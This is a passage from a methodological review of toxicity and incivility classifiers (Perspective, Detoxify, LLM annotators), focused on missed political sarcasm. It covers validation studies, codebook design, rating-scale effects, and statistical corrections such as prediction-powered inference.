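| Correlation with toxicity score | 0.442 | 0.408 |
| Recall (toxic contributions that scored above average) | 0.707 | 0.833 |
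| Precision (above-average contributions that were toxic) | 0.653 | 0.242 |

The two precision figures differ because the authors disagreed about how much of the debate was toxic. Both judged the same above-average contributions, but the first called 65% of them toxic and the second 24%. Combined with recall, these figures show that the first author labeled about 3.2 times as many contributions toxic overall (0.653 ÷ 0.707 against 0.242 ÷ 0.833). With totals that far apart, the correlation between the two authors' labels can't have been higher than about 0.51. Perspective agreed with each author nearly as well as they could have agreed with each other.

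This counts in Perspective's favor, but it also means the test had no firm standard. The scores were still informative. Assuming 30% of the contributions scored above average, which fits the published distribution, the first author judged 65% of those toxic and only about 12% of the rest.

But this result depends on the unusually low cutoff. The average score in the whole collection was 0.054, so a speech scoring 0.06 counted as toxic. Given the published average and spread, at most 2% of all contributions can have scored 0.5 or more. At that more common threshold, Perspective would have missed roughly 90% or more of what the first author called toxic. The Canadian results therefore support comparing average scores, but not counting speeches above 0.5.

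They also don't show which attacks fell below the average. Toxicity scores in this collection correlated at 0.917 with Perspective's insult scores, so ranking speeches by toxicity was close to ranking them by insult score. Speeches that mock the government without insulting anyone could easily be among the 17% to 29% of toxic contributions that scored low.

The best published figures come from a study of TikTok videos about the 2024 American election. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Manual validation of toxicity detection*, chose 100 videos at random. Two people labeled each transcript toxic or non-toxic and settled their disagreements by discussion. Perspective's scores, split at the median for the whole collection, matched the final labels 92% of the time. Precision, recall and F1 were also 0.92.

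These numbers are consistent with people finding 50 videos toxic and Perspective catching 46 of them, missing 4 and wrongly flagging 4 others. That is strong agreement, close to what one would expect from a third annotator. The two annotators' kappa of 0.79 implies that they agreed on about 90% of videos before discussing them.

A median cutoff makes such a result possible only under particular conditions. It always flags about half the collection, so it works well when people also find about half the texts toxic. If they had found 5% toxic, precision couldn't have been higher than about 0.10. The median can also be a very low score. The following invented collection reproduces all of the published TikTok figures:

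| Type of video | Videos | Score | Flagged above the median (0.10) | Flagged above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 30 | 0.60 | 30 | 30 |
| Milder open attacks | 16 | 0.15 | 16 | 0 |
| Sarcastic attacks | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Civil, about crime or war | 4 | 0.15 | 4 | 0 |
| Other civil videos | 46 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting Perspective's scores at the median gives 92% accuracy and a recall of 0.92. The usual threshold of 0.50 gives 80% accuracy and a recall of 0.60. Perspective misses every sarcastic video at both thresholds, but there are too few to lower the overall figures much.

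The real sample is too small to rule this out. With 50 toxic videos, a recall of 0.92 is compatible with a true value from about 0.81 to 0.97. Even if the sample contained a handful of sarcastic videos, that would be too few to estimate recall for them reliably. Biswas and colleagues also had people judge whether a video's transcript was more toxic than its caption in 100 pairs, and Perspective's scores matched their judgments 90% of the time. That task was easier because many captions consisted only of hashtags.

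All three favorable studies also asked people whether a text was toxic, and two of them gave Perspective's own definition. Gervais and colleagues instead used human coding of political incivility, and the news study used ratings of how rude, hostile, quarrelsome and agitated a passage seemed. If raters think that sarcastic congratulations on a failed timetable are disrespectful but wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion, a low score from Perspective counts as correct in a test of toxicity but as a miss in a test of incivility.

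A researcher who checks Perspective's scores against toxicity labels has grounds for reporting toxicity. To report incivility, they would need to show that the scores also match human judgments of incivility.

### Indirect attacks online

Studies of online comments contain far more data about what Perspective misses, although much of the material isn't political. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. The correlation between these ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.39. The researchers deliberately included many comments with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, where people disagree most, so the correlation might differ in a random sample.

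Raters judged only 2% of the comments that scored below 0.1 to be toxic. But most comments in an ordinary collection score low, so even that rate would mean many missed toxic comments.

Kumar and colleagues then read 100 of the comments that people had rated furthest above Perspective's score. Attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them. Another 17% were political messages that people found toxic, 11% were adult content and 9% were threats of violence or rape. The researchers didn't report sarcasm as a theme.

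This doesn't mean that sarcasm was rare. Raters saw each comment without its context, and Kumar and colleagues note that this could make it hard to tell toxic comments from sarcastic or joking ones. The list also shows that people and Perspective can disagree for reasons unrelated to subtlety. The political example is a tweet in capital letters that calls Republicans clowns. People rated it 0.75 and Perspective gave it 0.48, which is not a low score. In another comment, someone had put a swear word in the middle of "nobody" without spaces, and Perspective gave it 0.21. With spaces, the score rose to 0.93.

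A much smaller collection does include sarcasm. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 sentences to expose Perspective's weaknesses and called the set SASS, for Selected Adversarial SemanticS. Its ten categories have 25 sentences each. Eight contain toxic sentences that should be difficult for Perspective, and the other two contain harmless ones. The researchers rated the sentences themselves without seeing one another's ratings. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

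| Category | Researchers' rating | Perspective's score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Stereotyping | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Classism | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Misogyny | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Blackmail | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Sarcasm | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Gaslighting | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Harmless but likely to score high | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary harmless sentences | 0.01 | 0.10 |

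The best-known example from SASS compliments someone on a dress and adds that they would probably look even better without it. The researchers rated it 0.85 and Perspective rated it 0.23, but it belongs to the sexual harassment category, so it isn't evidence about sarcasm. A better example is a sentence saying that nobody should live without water, electricity and schooling, "Except for poor people", which scored 0.11.

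Of the eight toxic categories in SASS, Perspective did least badly on sarcasm, on average. Sarcastic sentences got the highest average score, and that score was the closest to the researchers' rating. Each category has only 25 sentences, so a few sarcastic ones with rude wording could have caused this. Still, SASS doesn't support the idea that sarcasm is harder for Perspective than other attacks without rude words.

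SASS also can't be used to measure how often Perspective misses toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's recall was 0.05, or about 9 of the 181 sentences that the researchers considered toxic. The test's design guaranteed most of those misses, because for each category the researchers kept 15 sentences only after checking that Perspective scored them below 0.5. Even if every remaining toxic sentence had scored above 0.5, recall would have been about 0.44. The researchers also rated each sentence as if the writer were malicious and the context hostile. Many ambiguous remarks become toxic under those assumptions, but Perspective received only the text of each sentence.

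Sarcasm and implicit hate need separate treatment because they are difficult for different reasons. Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or threats, and much of it is sincere, such as a comment that boys are better at math than girls. Hartmann and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate that depended on background knowledge. But the same stereotypes recur in thousands of comments, so a model with better labels could learn them. Sarcasm can depend on a one-off event, as when someone congratulates a minister on a timetable that failed that morning, and a similar comment may never appear again.

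Jigsaw's test of covertly toxic speech includes both sarcasm and stereotypes in comments about identity groups, so its models may have scored low mainly because they missed stereotypes. A model could improve on the test without getting better at recognizing political sarcasm.

The collection of Canadian newspaper comments is more useful here because it has a separate label for sarcasm. *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* reports 1,897 sarcastic comments after data cleaning. In one example from the paper, a commenter suggests that another write again because they still haven't used a few right-wing buzzwords.

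Annotators agreed about sarcasm almost as much as about hostility, with scores of 0.34 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models trained on the collection still did much worse on sarcasm, so unreliable labels are unlikely to be the main reason.

These studies trained new models and didn't measure what Perspective misses. Anyone with access to Perspective could score the sarcastic comments before the service closes. All of them are 250 characters or shorter, so the 501-character limit wouldn't interfere. The comments would first need new ratings of incivility, because annotators could mark a fault in a comment and still call it healthy, as they did for at least about 2,400 comments. Counting every low-scoring sarcastic comment as a miss would therefore exaggerate the problem.

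### Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint

Researchers who lose access to Perspective can switch to other ready-made classifiers. Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. Anyone can download it, keep a copy and get the same scores later. However, Unitary trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw organized, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that it therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Unitary also warns in the documentation that Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

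Detoxify probably misses sarcasm too, because it was trained on the same kind of labels as Perspective. Using Detoxify avoids dependence on a service that can change or disappear, but researchers still need to validate it on political speech.

*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify to measure incivility in posts by American legislators. The researchers labeled some posts by hand and chose 0.82 as the cutoff. Of about 3 million tweets, 24,242 (about 0.8%) scored higher. A high cutoff may well ensure that most flagged tweets are uncivil, but it misses a mocking tweet that scores 0.05. If people would find 5% of legislators' tweets uncivil, recall could be at most 0.16, even if every flagged tweet was uncivil.

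OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that checks text for thirteen fixed categories of harmful content. The categories cover content a platform might want to block, such as threats and hate, so the service doesn't measure political incivility either. OpenAI can also change the model without changing the name researchers use to request it, which would make scores from different months hard to compare.

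Some researchers use agreement with Perspective to show that an alternative works. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored 5 million American political tweets with Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint. They found strong positive correlations between Perspective's scores and those of both alternatives. This supports their use of the alternatives to check whether their own results depended on the choice of classifier. It can't show whether the alternatives also miss sarcasm, as this invented set of 100 tweets illustrates:

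| Type of tweet | Tweets | Perspective's score | Second classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sarcastic attacks | 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Civil tweets | 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The second classifier catches all five sarcastic attacks that Perspective misses, yet the correlation between their scores is 0.84. If it missed all five, the correlation would be 1. Because sarcastic attacks are only a small part of the collection, a classifier that catches them can correlate with Perspective almost as strongly as one that misses them. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing each classifier's scores for sarcastic texts that people have rated uncivil with its scores for equally uncivil insults.

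Beating Perspective on a standard test has a similar limitation. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained and released a toxicity detector that predicts crowd workers' labels more accurately than Perspective does on Civil Comments, a large collection of news-site comments. If the workers took a sarcastic remark for praise, predicting their labels more accurately means giving the remark an even lower toxicity score.

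## Choosing a replacement: language models and purpose-built classifiers

A replacement trained on Jigsaw's labels will probably miss the same sarcastic remarks as Perspective. Researchers can instead have raters label new training examples using a better definition of incivility, or give that definition to a language model that follows instructions. The definition given to the model is usually a codebook, the set of rules that human coders use. The table compares the main options.

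| Option | What it could do with sarcasm | Main cost | Can others reproduce the scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open toxicity classifier, such as Detoxify | Catch little beyond what Jigsaw's raters noticed | Almost none | Yes, with a saved copy |
| Safety model given a written policy | Apply a policy that covers mockery | Computing | Yes, with a saved copy and the policy |
| Classifier trained on one's own ratings | Learn kinds of sarcasm that recur in the examples | Thousands of human ratings | Yes, if the researcher releases the model |
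| General language model given a codebook | Use background knowledge and any context supplied | A few dollars per million posts for a small model, much more for a large one | Almost entirely for open models, partly for hosted ones |

All four need a validation sample from the researcher's own corpus.

### Ready-made classifiers and safety models

Detoxify's scores correlate strongly with Perspective's, so it suits someone who needs to extend an old series of Perspective scores and can accept the same errors. It covers only 7 languages, while Perspective covers 18. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar open classifier, trained on Civil Comments, to measure incivility in Reddit's largest political forum.

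Safety models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma check a text against a policy that the user supplies. A policy could, for instance, prohibit praise meant to humiliate. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the person who writes the policy then decides what counts as toxic, and that researchers may track policy versions no better than Jigsaw tracked model versions. Nobody seems to have tested these models on sarcastic political speech. Their developers built them to catch dangerous content, so they may well be worse at sarcasm than a general model of the same size.

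### Training a classifier on one's own ratings

Computing is a small part of the effort of training a classifier. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) trained 20 Turkish hate-speech classifiers in about 1.8 hours on a single graphics processor.

Ratings cost far more because sarcasm is uncommon. In the Canadian newspaper comments, 4.3% were sarcastic, so a random sample would need about 11,600 comments to include 500 sarcastic ones. Coders in *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024) took about 15 seconds per tweet. At that speed, rating each comment five times would take about 240 hours and cost about $3,600 at $15 an hour. Longer passages would cost more.

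A custom classifier trained on too few sarcastic examples can repeat Perspective's mistakes. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained theirs on two ordinary hate-speech collections, with roughly 9,000 and 11,000 training posts. On new material, recall was 0.66 to 0.82 for literal hate and 0.29 to 0.40 for sarcastic hate. Mármol-Romero, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues took a more promising approach in *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish*. They had people rate 4,011 comments from 16 news outlets as non-toxic, slightly toxic or toxic, with irony, sarcasm and indirect aggression specifically in mind.

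Existing sarcasm collections can save money, but a classifier trained on them may learn the wrong cues. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes a standard collection of debate-forum posts in which sarcastic posts average 42 words and the others 56. A classifier could beat chance on it by labeling shorter posts as sarcastic. Another large collection relies on Reddit users who mark their own sarcasm with "/s". According to *CEI* (2026), models trained on those tags learn signs of sarcasm that differ from the way speakers intend it.

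Training a model on explanations may reduce the number of examples it needs. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied mock politeness, which is hostility expressed in polite words, using lines from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. They trained a small language model on 338 worked explanations of what characters meant and how listeners took it, then put it through several rounds of trial and error with automatic rewards. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the drama rose from 37% to 67%, but on a test of English sarcasm, its F1 for sarcastic texts rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. Most of the improvement was apparently specific to the drama or to that style of question, so a classifier trained on one parliament's sarcasm may not work on another's.

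### How well language models rate toxicity

González-Bustamante compared Perspective with 15 language models on 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile. Two coders labeled each tweet using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and the language models received the same instructions. The counts in the last two columns are based on a total of about 534 toxic tweets, inferred from the published figures.

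| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Toxic tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 244 | 0 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 107 | 11 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral (open) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 100 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.74 | 5 | 191 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1 | 332 |

Perspective at the lower threshold had the best F1, 0.88 compared with 0.84 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o missed almost no toxic tweets but flagged 41% of the harmless ones. Perspective's recall would probably be lower in an ordinary corpus, because González-Bustamante sampled tweets evenly across Perspective's range of scores. Only a fifth scored 0.20 or lower, where missed sarcasm is most likely. The study didn't report results for sarcastic tweets separately.

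These models are now old, but researchers soon began using newer ones in place of Perspective. Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025), in *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, wanted to measure how severe toxicity was, which Perspective's scores don't measure. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to rate the toxicity of about 4.65 million posts on American immigration on a scale of 1 to 5, at a total cost of $20.52.

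Before choosing Gemma, Joh and colleagues tested it on RTP-LX, a public benchmark of toxic prompts and outputs for language models. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.72. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano reached 0.77 but cost nearly ten times as much. Joh and colleagues didn't report checking Gemma's toxicity ratings against human ratings of the posts in their study, or testing it on sarcasm.

Small language models can evidently be misled by surface cues too. In an earlier step of the same study, the researchers used another small model, Gemma 2 9B, to remove irrelevant posts, and it labeled a post about photographing migrating birds as being about immigration.

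### How well language models handle sarcasm

Metin and Keküllüoğlu's Turkish study reports recall separately for sarcastic entries. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site, and three people labeled each for hate speech and sarcasm. Of these, 248 are hateful (154 literal, 94 sarcastic) and 231 are not (124 literal, 107 sarcastic). GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 received a definition of hate speech but no examples. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

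| Model | Recall, literal hate | Recall, sarcastic hate | False alarms, literal entries | False alarms, sarcastic entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.76 | 42% | 60% |
| One of the trained classifiers | 0.79 | 0.37 | 14% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 caught more than twice as much sarcastic hate as the trained classifier, but it also flagged over half of the harmless sarcasm. A model that flagged entries at random would flag hateful and harmless sarcasm at the same rate, so the gap between those rates roughly measures how well a model tells them apart. The gap is 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.22 for the trained classifier, so most of GPT-4.1's advantage on sarcasm came from flagging more sarcastic entries of every kind.

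Metin and Keküllüoğlu found that the language models often mistook sarcastic political comments and criticism for hate. In a study of incivility, the same tendency would inflate the scores of anyone who uses satire. A codebook that explicitly excludes political criticism might help, but they didn't test one.

Newer models are much better at a related task. Kang and colleagues gave language models scenes from the drama, along with a list of characters, and asked them to classify lines as genuinely polite, mockingly polite or openly rude. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within days. Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that he may not be the father.

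| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.6% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 77.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (open, small) | 47.2% |

Guessing would get about a third right. The percentages are consistent with a test of 106 lines, so the true accuracy of the best two models could be from about 82% to 94%. Kang and colleagues reported overall accuracy for this task without giving recall for mock politeness, so the best models could still mistake some sincere compliments for mockery.

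Fictional court intrigue in Chinese is also very different from a parliamentary debate. Nobody seems to have published recall for sarcastic incivility in English political speech with models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, or to have rerun Hede and colleagues' news passages with a current model. A rerun would take little work, since there are only 219 passages and people have already rated them. It would also need some new passages, because a current model's training data may include the published paper, which identifies several passages as sarcastic.

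### Writing a codebook entry for sarcasm

People and models should work from the same codebook, because otherwise a disagreement between them may only reflect different instructions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) followed this rule in its validation studies, changing little more than the models' answer format. Under one of its codebooks, coders also see the text before and after the sentence they're judging, which is particularly useful for detecting sarcasm.

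An entry for parliamentary speech might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Instruction |
|---|---|
| What to judge | Judge only the marked remark. Use the previous remark and the background note to work out what it means. |
| Sarcasm | The speaker says something they plainly don't mean, or repeats someone's words to mock them. |
| Label as uncivil | Sarcasm that belittles a person or group. |
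| Label as civil | Friendly teasing, sincere praise, and sarcasm aimed only at a policy, decision or event. |
| Label as unclear | The remark could be sincere, and the context doesn't settle the question. |
| Answer | State the intended meaning in one sentence, name the target, then give the label. |

Reviewers can tell why an answer is wrong by reading the intended meaning the model gave. If it described the remark as sincere congratulations, it missed the sarcasm. If it described the remark as mockery of the timetable but still answered "civil", it recognized the sarcasm and applied the rule about targets.

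The jibe about the failed rail timetable, "Congratulations to the minister on a triumph of planning", gets different labels under two reasonable definitions:

| Definition of uncivil sarcasm | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It belittles a person or group. Mocking a decision or its results isn't enough. | Civil | The remark mocks the timetable and doesn't mention the minister's character or intelligence. |
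| It shows disrespect for a person, an idea or a policy. | Uncivil | The false praise ridicules the minister's plan. |

Some coders using the narrower definition would object that a failed plan reflects on the minister's competence, so the entry also needs to say whether mocking someone's competence counts as belittling them.

A model may also ignore the definition it is given and rely on its own idea of incivility. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having three models label the same texts under competing definitions of a concept, then under paraphrases of a single definition. If a model follows the definition, changing the definition should alter more labels than rewording it. For protest, changing the definition altered 40% to 47% of labels, while rewording it altered 6% to 12%. For example,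 all three models counted a picket by striking nurses as a protest under one definition but not under a later edition that left out labor strikes.

Changing the definition of hate speech altered far fewer labels, only 3% to 5%, largely because few of the texts were hateful under any definition. But the share that Gemma 4 labeled as hate speech ranged from 0.3% to 2.8% depending on the definition, a ninefold difference. Incivility is also rare in many collections of political texts, so changing its definition could alter few labels and still multiply the estimate of how common it is.

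More detailed instructions don't always help. Kang and colleagues added a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, and accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points in all three models they tested. In another study, cited by Mamaev and colleagues, a fuller codebook raised F1 from 0.46 to 0.63. Asking the model to reason also has mixed effects. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which step-by-step reasoning could make sarcasm detection worse, while Kang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped some models and not others. The best approach is to compare several versions of the prompt on one part of the validation sample and test the best one on the rest.

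### How the rating scale changes the answer

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models rate 5,000 news-site comments for toxicity on 16 different scales. They varied the number of points, whether decimals were allowed, and whether the scale included negative numbers. They converted the scores to a common range and divided it into low, middle and high toxicity. Changing one feature of the scale moved 29% to 40% of the comments into a different category.

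Including negative numbers in the scale had the largest effect. When decimals were allowed, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the high category on scales centered on zero, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. The models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", although the instructions assigned that meaning to the lowest number. A score of 2 is 70% of the way up a scale from −5 to 5, but 20% of the way up a scale from 0 to 10.

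Detailed scoring rubrics didn't make the ratings more stable, and extra reasoning barely helped. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for toxicity, which seems right for incivility too. They also advise repeating the main analysis on at least one other scale. If the order of senators changes when they are rated from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, the ranking isn't reliable enough to publish.

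The models' toxicity scores correlated with the human labels at only 0.24 to 0.38, far below the 0.72 that Joh and colleagues found on RTP-LX. The two studies used different texts, models and kinds of correlation. Jo and colleagues suggest that their figures were also low because they asked the models how toxic each comment was, while the human labels recorded how many raters objected. Either way, a good correlation on a public benchmark doesn't show that a model will work on a different corpus.

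### Testing for political slant

Wang and colleagues cite studies finding that ChatGPT tends to favor Democratic positions in American politics. Those studies measured the model's political leanings, which may not affect its incivility ratings. If they do, the model could label mockery from one party as fair criticism and similar mockery from the other as contempt.

To check for this, researchers can have a politically balanced panel rate speeches from both parties for incivility. Suppose the panel's average rating for sarcastic attacks is 60 out of 100 for each party, while the model's is 50 for Democrats and 58 for Republicans. The model scores both parties too low, but the 8-point gap would distort any comparison between them. Researchers should run the check separately for sarcasm, because a model could score both parties' open insults consistently but their sarcasm unevenly.

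Swapping the names of politicians or parties is cheaper but less reliable for sarcasm, which often depends on facts about the target. A joke about a politician's proposal for Fourth of July fireworks stops making sense if the new name belongs to someone who never proposed any. Names can also help a model recognize familiar material. When Kang and colleagues renamed the drama's characters but kept the dialogue and relationships, the accuracy of one large model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 68% to 58%. A model may therefore understand jokes about a president better than jokes about an obscure legislator, and its error rates would then differ between politicians even if it had no political bias.

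### Reproducing the ratings

Mamaev and colleagues sent some of their texts to Claude Sonnet 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, a second time with the same prompt, and it repeated 91.8% of its 182 labels. They also reran two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, on a different computing platform, and about 99% of the labels stayed the same. For assassination reports, repeating Sonnet's prompt changed 12.2% of labels, about as many as paraphrasing the definition did (12.1%). Random variation alone could explain the apparent effect of the paraphrase.

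Their study also shows the risk of sending many texts in one request. They gave Sonnet up to 50 at a time, and on fake news it often assigned the same label to every text in a batch. When they resubmitted one batch, all 50 labels changed. Rating each text separately takes more requests but prevents texts from influencing one another's labels.

Researchers can often make an open model more consistent by setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to the minimum. In González-Bustamante's tests, open models then repeated their labels exactly, but OpenAI's models never fully did. Some newer hosted models, including both that Jo and colleagues used, don't allow the setting.

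A company can also replace or withdraw a hosted model, as Google is doing with Perspective. A dated version avoids unannounced changes only while it remains available. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers and ask researchers to publish their settings and prompts. With a hosted model, researchers should also save every raw answer and its date, so that others can check the analysis even if they can't repeat the ratings.

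### Spending a limited budget

Small models make it affordable to rate millions of posts, but the results on mock politeness suggest that they often misclassify indirect attacks. One way to save money is to use a cheap classifier first and send only the texts it flags to a stronger model. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) took this approach, keeping comments with Perspective scores of at least 0.578, about the top tenth, and using GPT-4.1 to identify whom they attacked. This is reasonable for studying blatant attacks, but it excludes sarcastic comments that Perspective scored below the cutoff, so GPT-4.1 couldn't recover them.

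To estimate how common incivility is, it's better to give the stronger model a random sample. If it labels 5% of 10,000 randomly chosen posts uncivil, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.4 percentage points. Rating the other millions of posts would reduce that margin but leave the model's errors unchanged. The money would be better spent on human ratings, which researchers can use to correct those errors.

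## Correcting estimates for the speech a classifier misses

Even the best language models mislabel some texts. A researcher can still estimate how much of a corpus is uncivil by having people rate a sample and using their ratings to correct the classifier's total. The correction must account for error rates that vary across the corpus.

### How misses distort a comparison

In symbols, the earlier formula for the flagged share *q* combines the true uncivil share *p*, the recall *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

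*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

In each of two invented sources, A and B, 20% of the texts are uncivil. All of A's uncivil texts are open attacks, while half of B's are open attacks and half are sarcastic. The classifier catches 80% of open attacks and 10% of sarcastic texts, and it wrongly flags 2% of civil texts. Its recall for B is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.45.

| | Source A | Source B |
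|---|---|---|
| Truly uncivil | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Uncivil and flagged | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| Civil but flagged | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Flagged in all | 17.6% | 10.6% |

A looks about two-thirds more uncivil than B. Using average scores instead of a threshold doesn't help. If open attacks score 0.70 on average, sarcastic ones 0.10 and civil texts 0.08, the average is 0.20 for A and 0.14 for B.

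Averaging over more text doesn't help either, because it only makes researchers more confident in a false result. With 100 texts from each source, the 7-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, so a careful researcher would attribute it to chance. With 1,000 from each, it is 4.5 standard errors and looks highly significant.

Uneven error can also reverse a real difference. If 30% of B were uncivil, and half of that incivility were still sarcastic, the classifier would flag 14.9% of B, and B would still look more civil than A even though it was actually less civil.

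Errors do less harm when recall (*s*) and the false-alarm rate (*f*) are the same for both sources, because the gap in flagged shares is then (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. With a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as a gap of 7.8 points in the same direction.

### Correcting with error rates

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction:

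*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to labels from language models and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The researcher estimates *s* and *f* from a validation sample. Estimating them once for all sources together saves money but can distort the estimate for a single source. With equal numbers of texts from A and B, the pooled recall is 0.625, so the estimate for A is (0.176 − 0.02) ÷ (0.625 − 0.02), or 25.8%.

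| | Source A | Source B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, uncorrected | 17.6% | 10.6% | 7.0 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 25.8% | 14.2% | 11.6 points |
| Corrected with each source's own rates | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |

The pooled correction gives the right average for the two sources, but it widens the false gap between them because it divides that gap by 0.605. A less accurate classifier would make the divisor smaller and widen the gap further.

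Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Language models graded exam answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one grader's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. A correction based on a separate validation sample for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times its true lead.

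The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with *s* − *f* at only 0.09, where 0 means guessing. When that difference is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of trying corrections until one gives a welcome answer. The same arithmetic applies to rating incivility, although grading exam answers is a different task.

### Adding the average difference

Another method corrects the total without estimating recall or the false-alarm rate. The researcher starts with the share of the whole corpus that the classifier flags, then adds the average difference between human and classifier labels in a random validation sample:

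corrected share = flagged share of the corpus + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

With uncivil labels coded as 1 and civil ones as 0, the human label minus the classifier's is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. A random sample of 500 texts from B should contain about 55 misses and 8 false alarms, so the average difference is (55 − 8) ÷ 500, or 9.4 percentage points. Adding this to B's 10.6% gives 20%. A sample of the same size from A should contain about 20 misses and 8 false alarms, which adds 2.4 points to A's 17.6% and also gives 20%.

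Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for many kinds of analysis in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages, which they call the difference estimator. Its estimates are right on average however bad the classifier is, because the sample is used to measure the classifier's errors directly. The classifier must not have been trained on the ratings used to correct it, or it will look more accurate on those texts than it is on the rest.

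A better classifier makes the estimate more precise. When the corpus is very large, the standard error is the square root of the variance of the differences divided by the number of ratings. In B, 11% of texts are misses and 1.6% are false alarms, so the variance is 0.126 − 0.094², or 0.117. With 500 ratings, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points.

| With 500 ratings | Source A | Source B |
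|---|---|---|
| Standard error, ratings alone | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Standard error, ratings plus classifier | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Ratings needed for the same precision without the classifier | about 1,440 | about 680 |

The classifier adds as much precision as about 940 extra ratings for A but only 180 for B. If all of B's incivility were sarcastic, using the classifier would raise the standard error slightly, from 1.79 to 1.84 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that multiplies the classifier's labels by a weight. A well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the ratings alone. In the all-sarcastic case, the best weight is about 0.37 and the standard error falls to 1.76 points, so the classifier still saves almost no ratings.

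The difference method also uses ratings more efficiently than the error-rate formula. With 500 ratings from B and B's own error rates, the formula has a standard error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the error from using the ratings alone. This is because the formula divides by a small number (0.43) and doesn't use the share of uncivil texts in the sample. The formula is more useful when that share doesn't represent the corpus, for example because the researcher deliberately collected extra uncivil texts.

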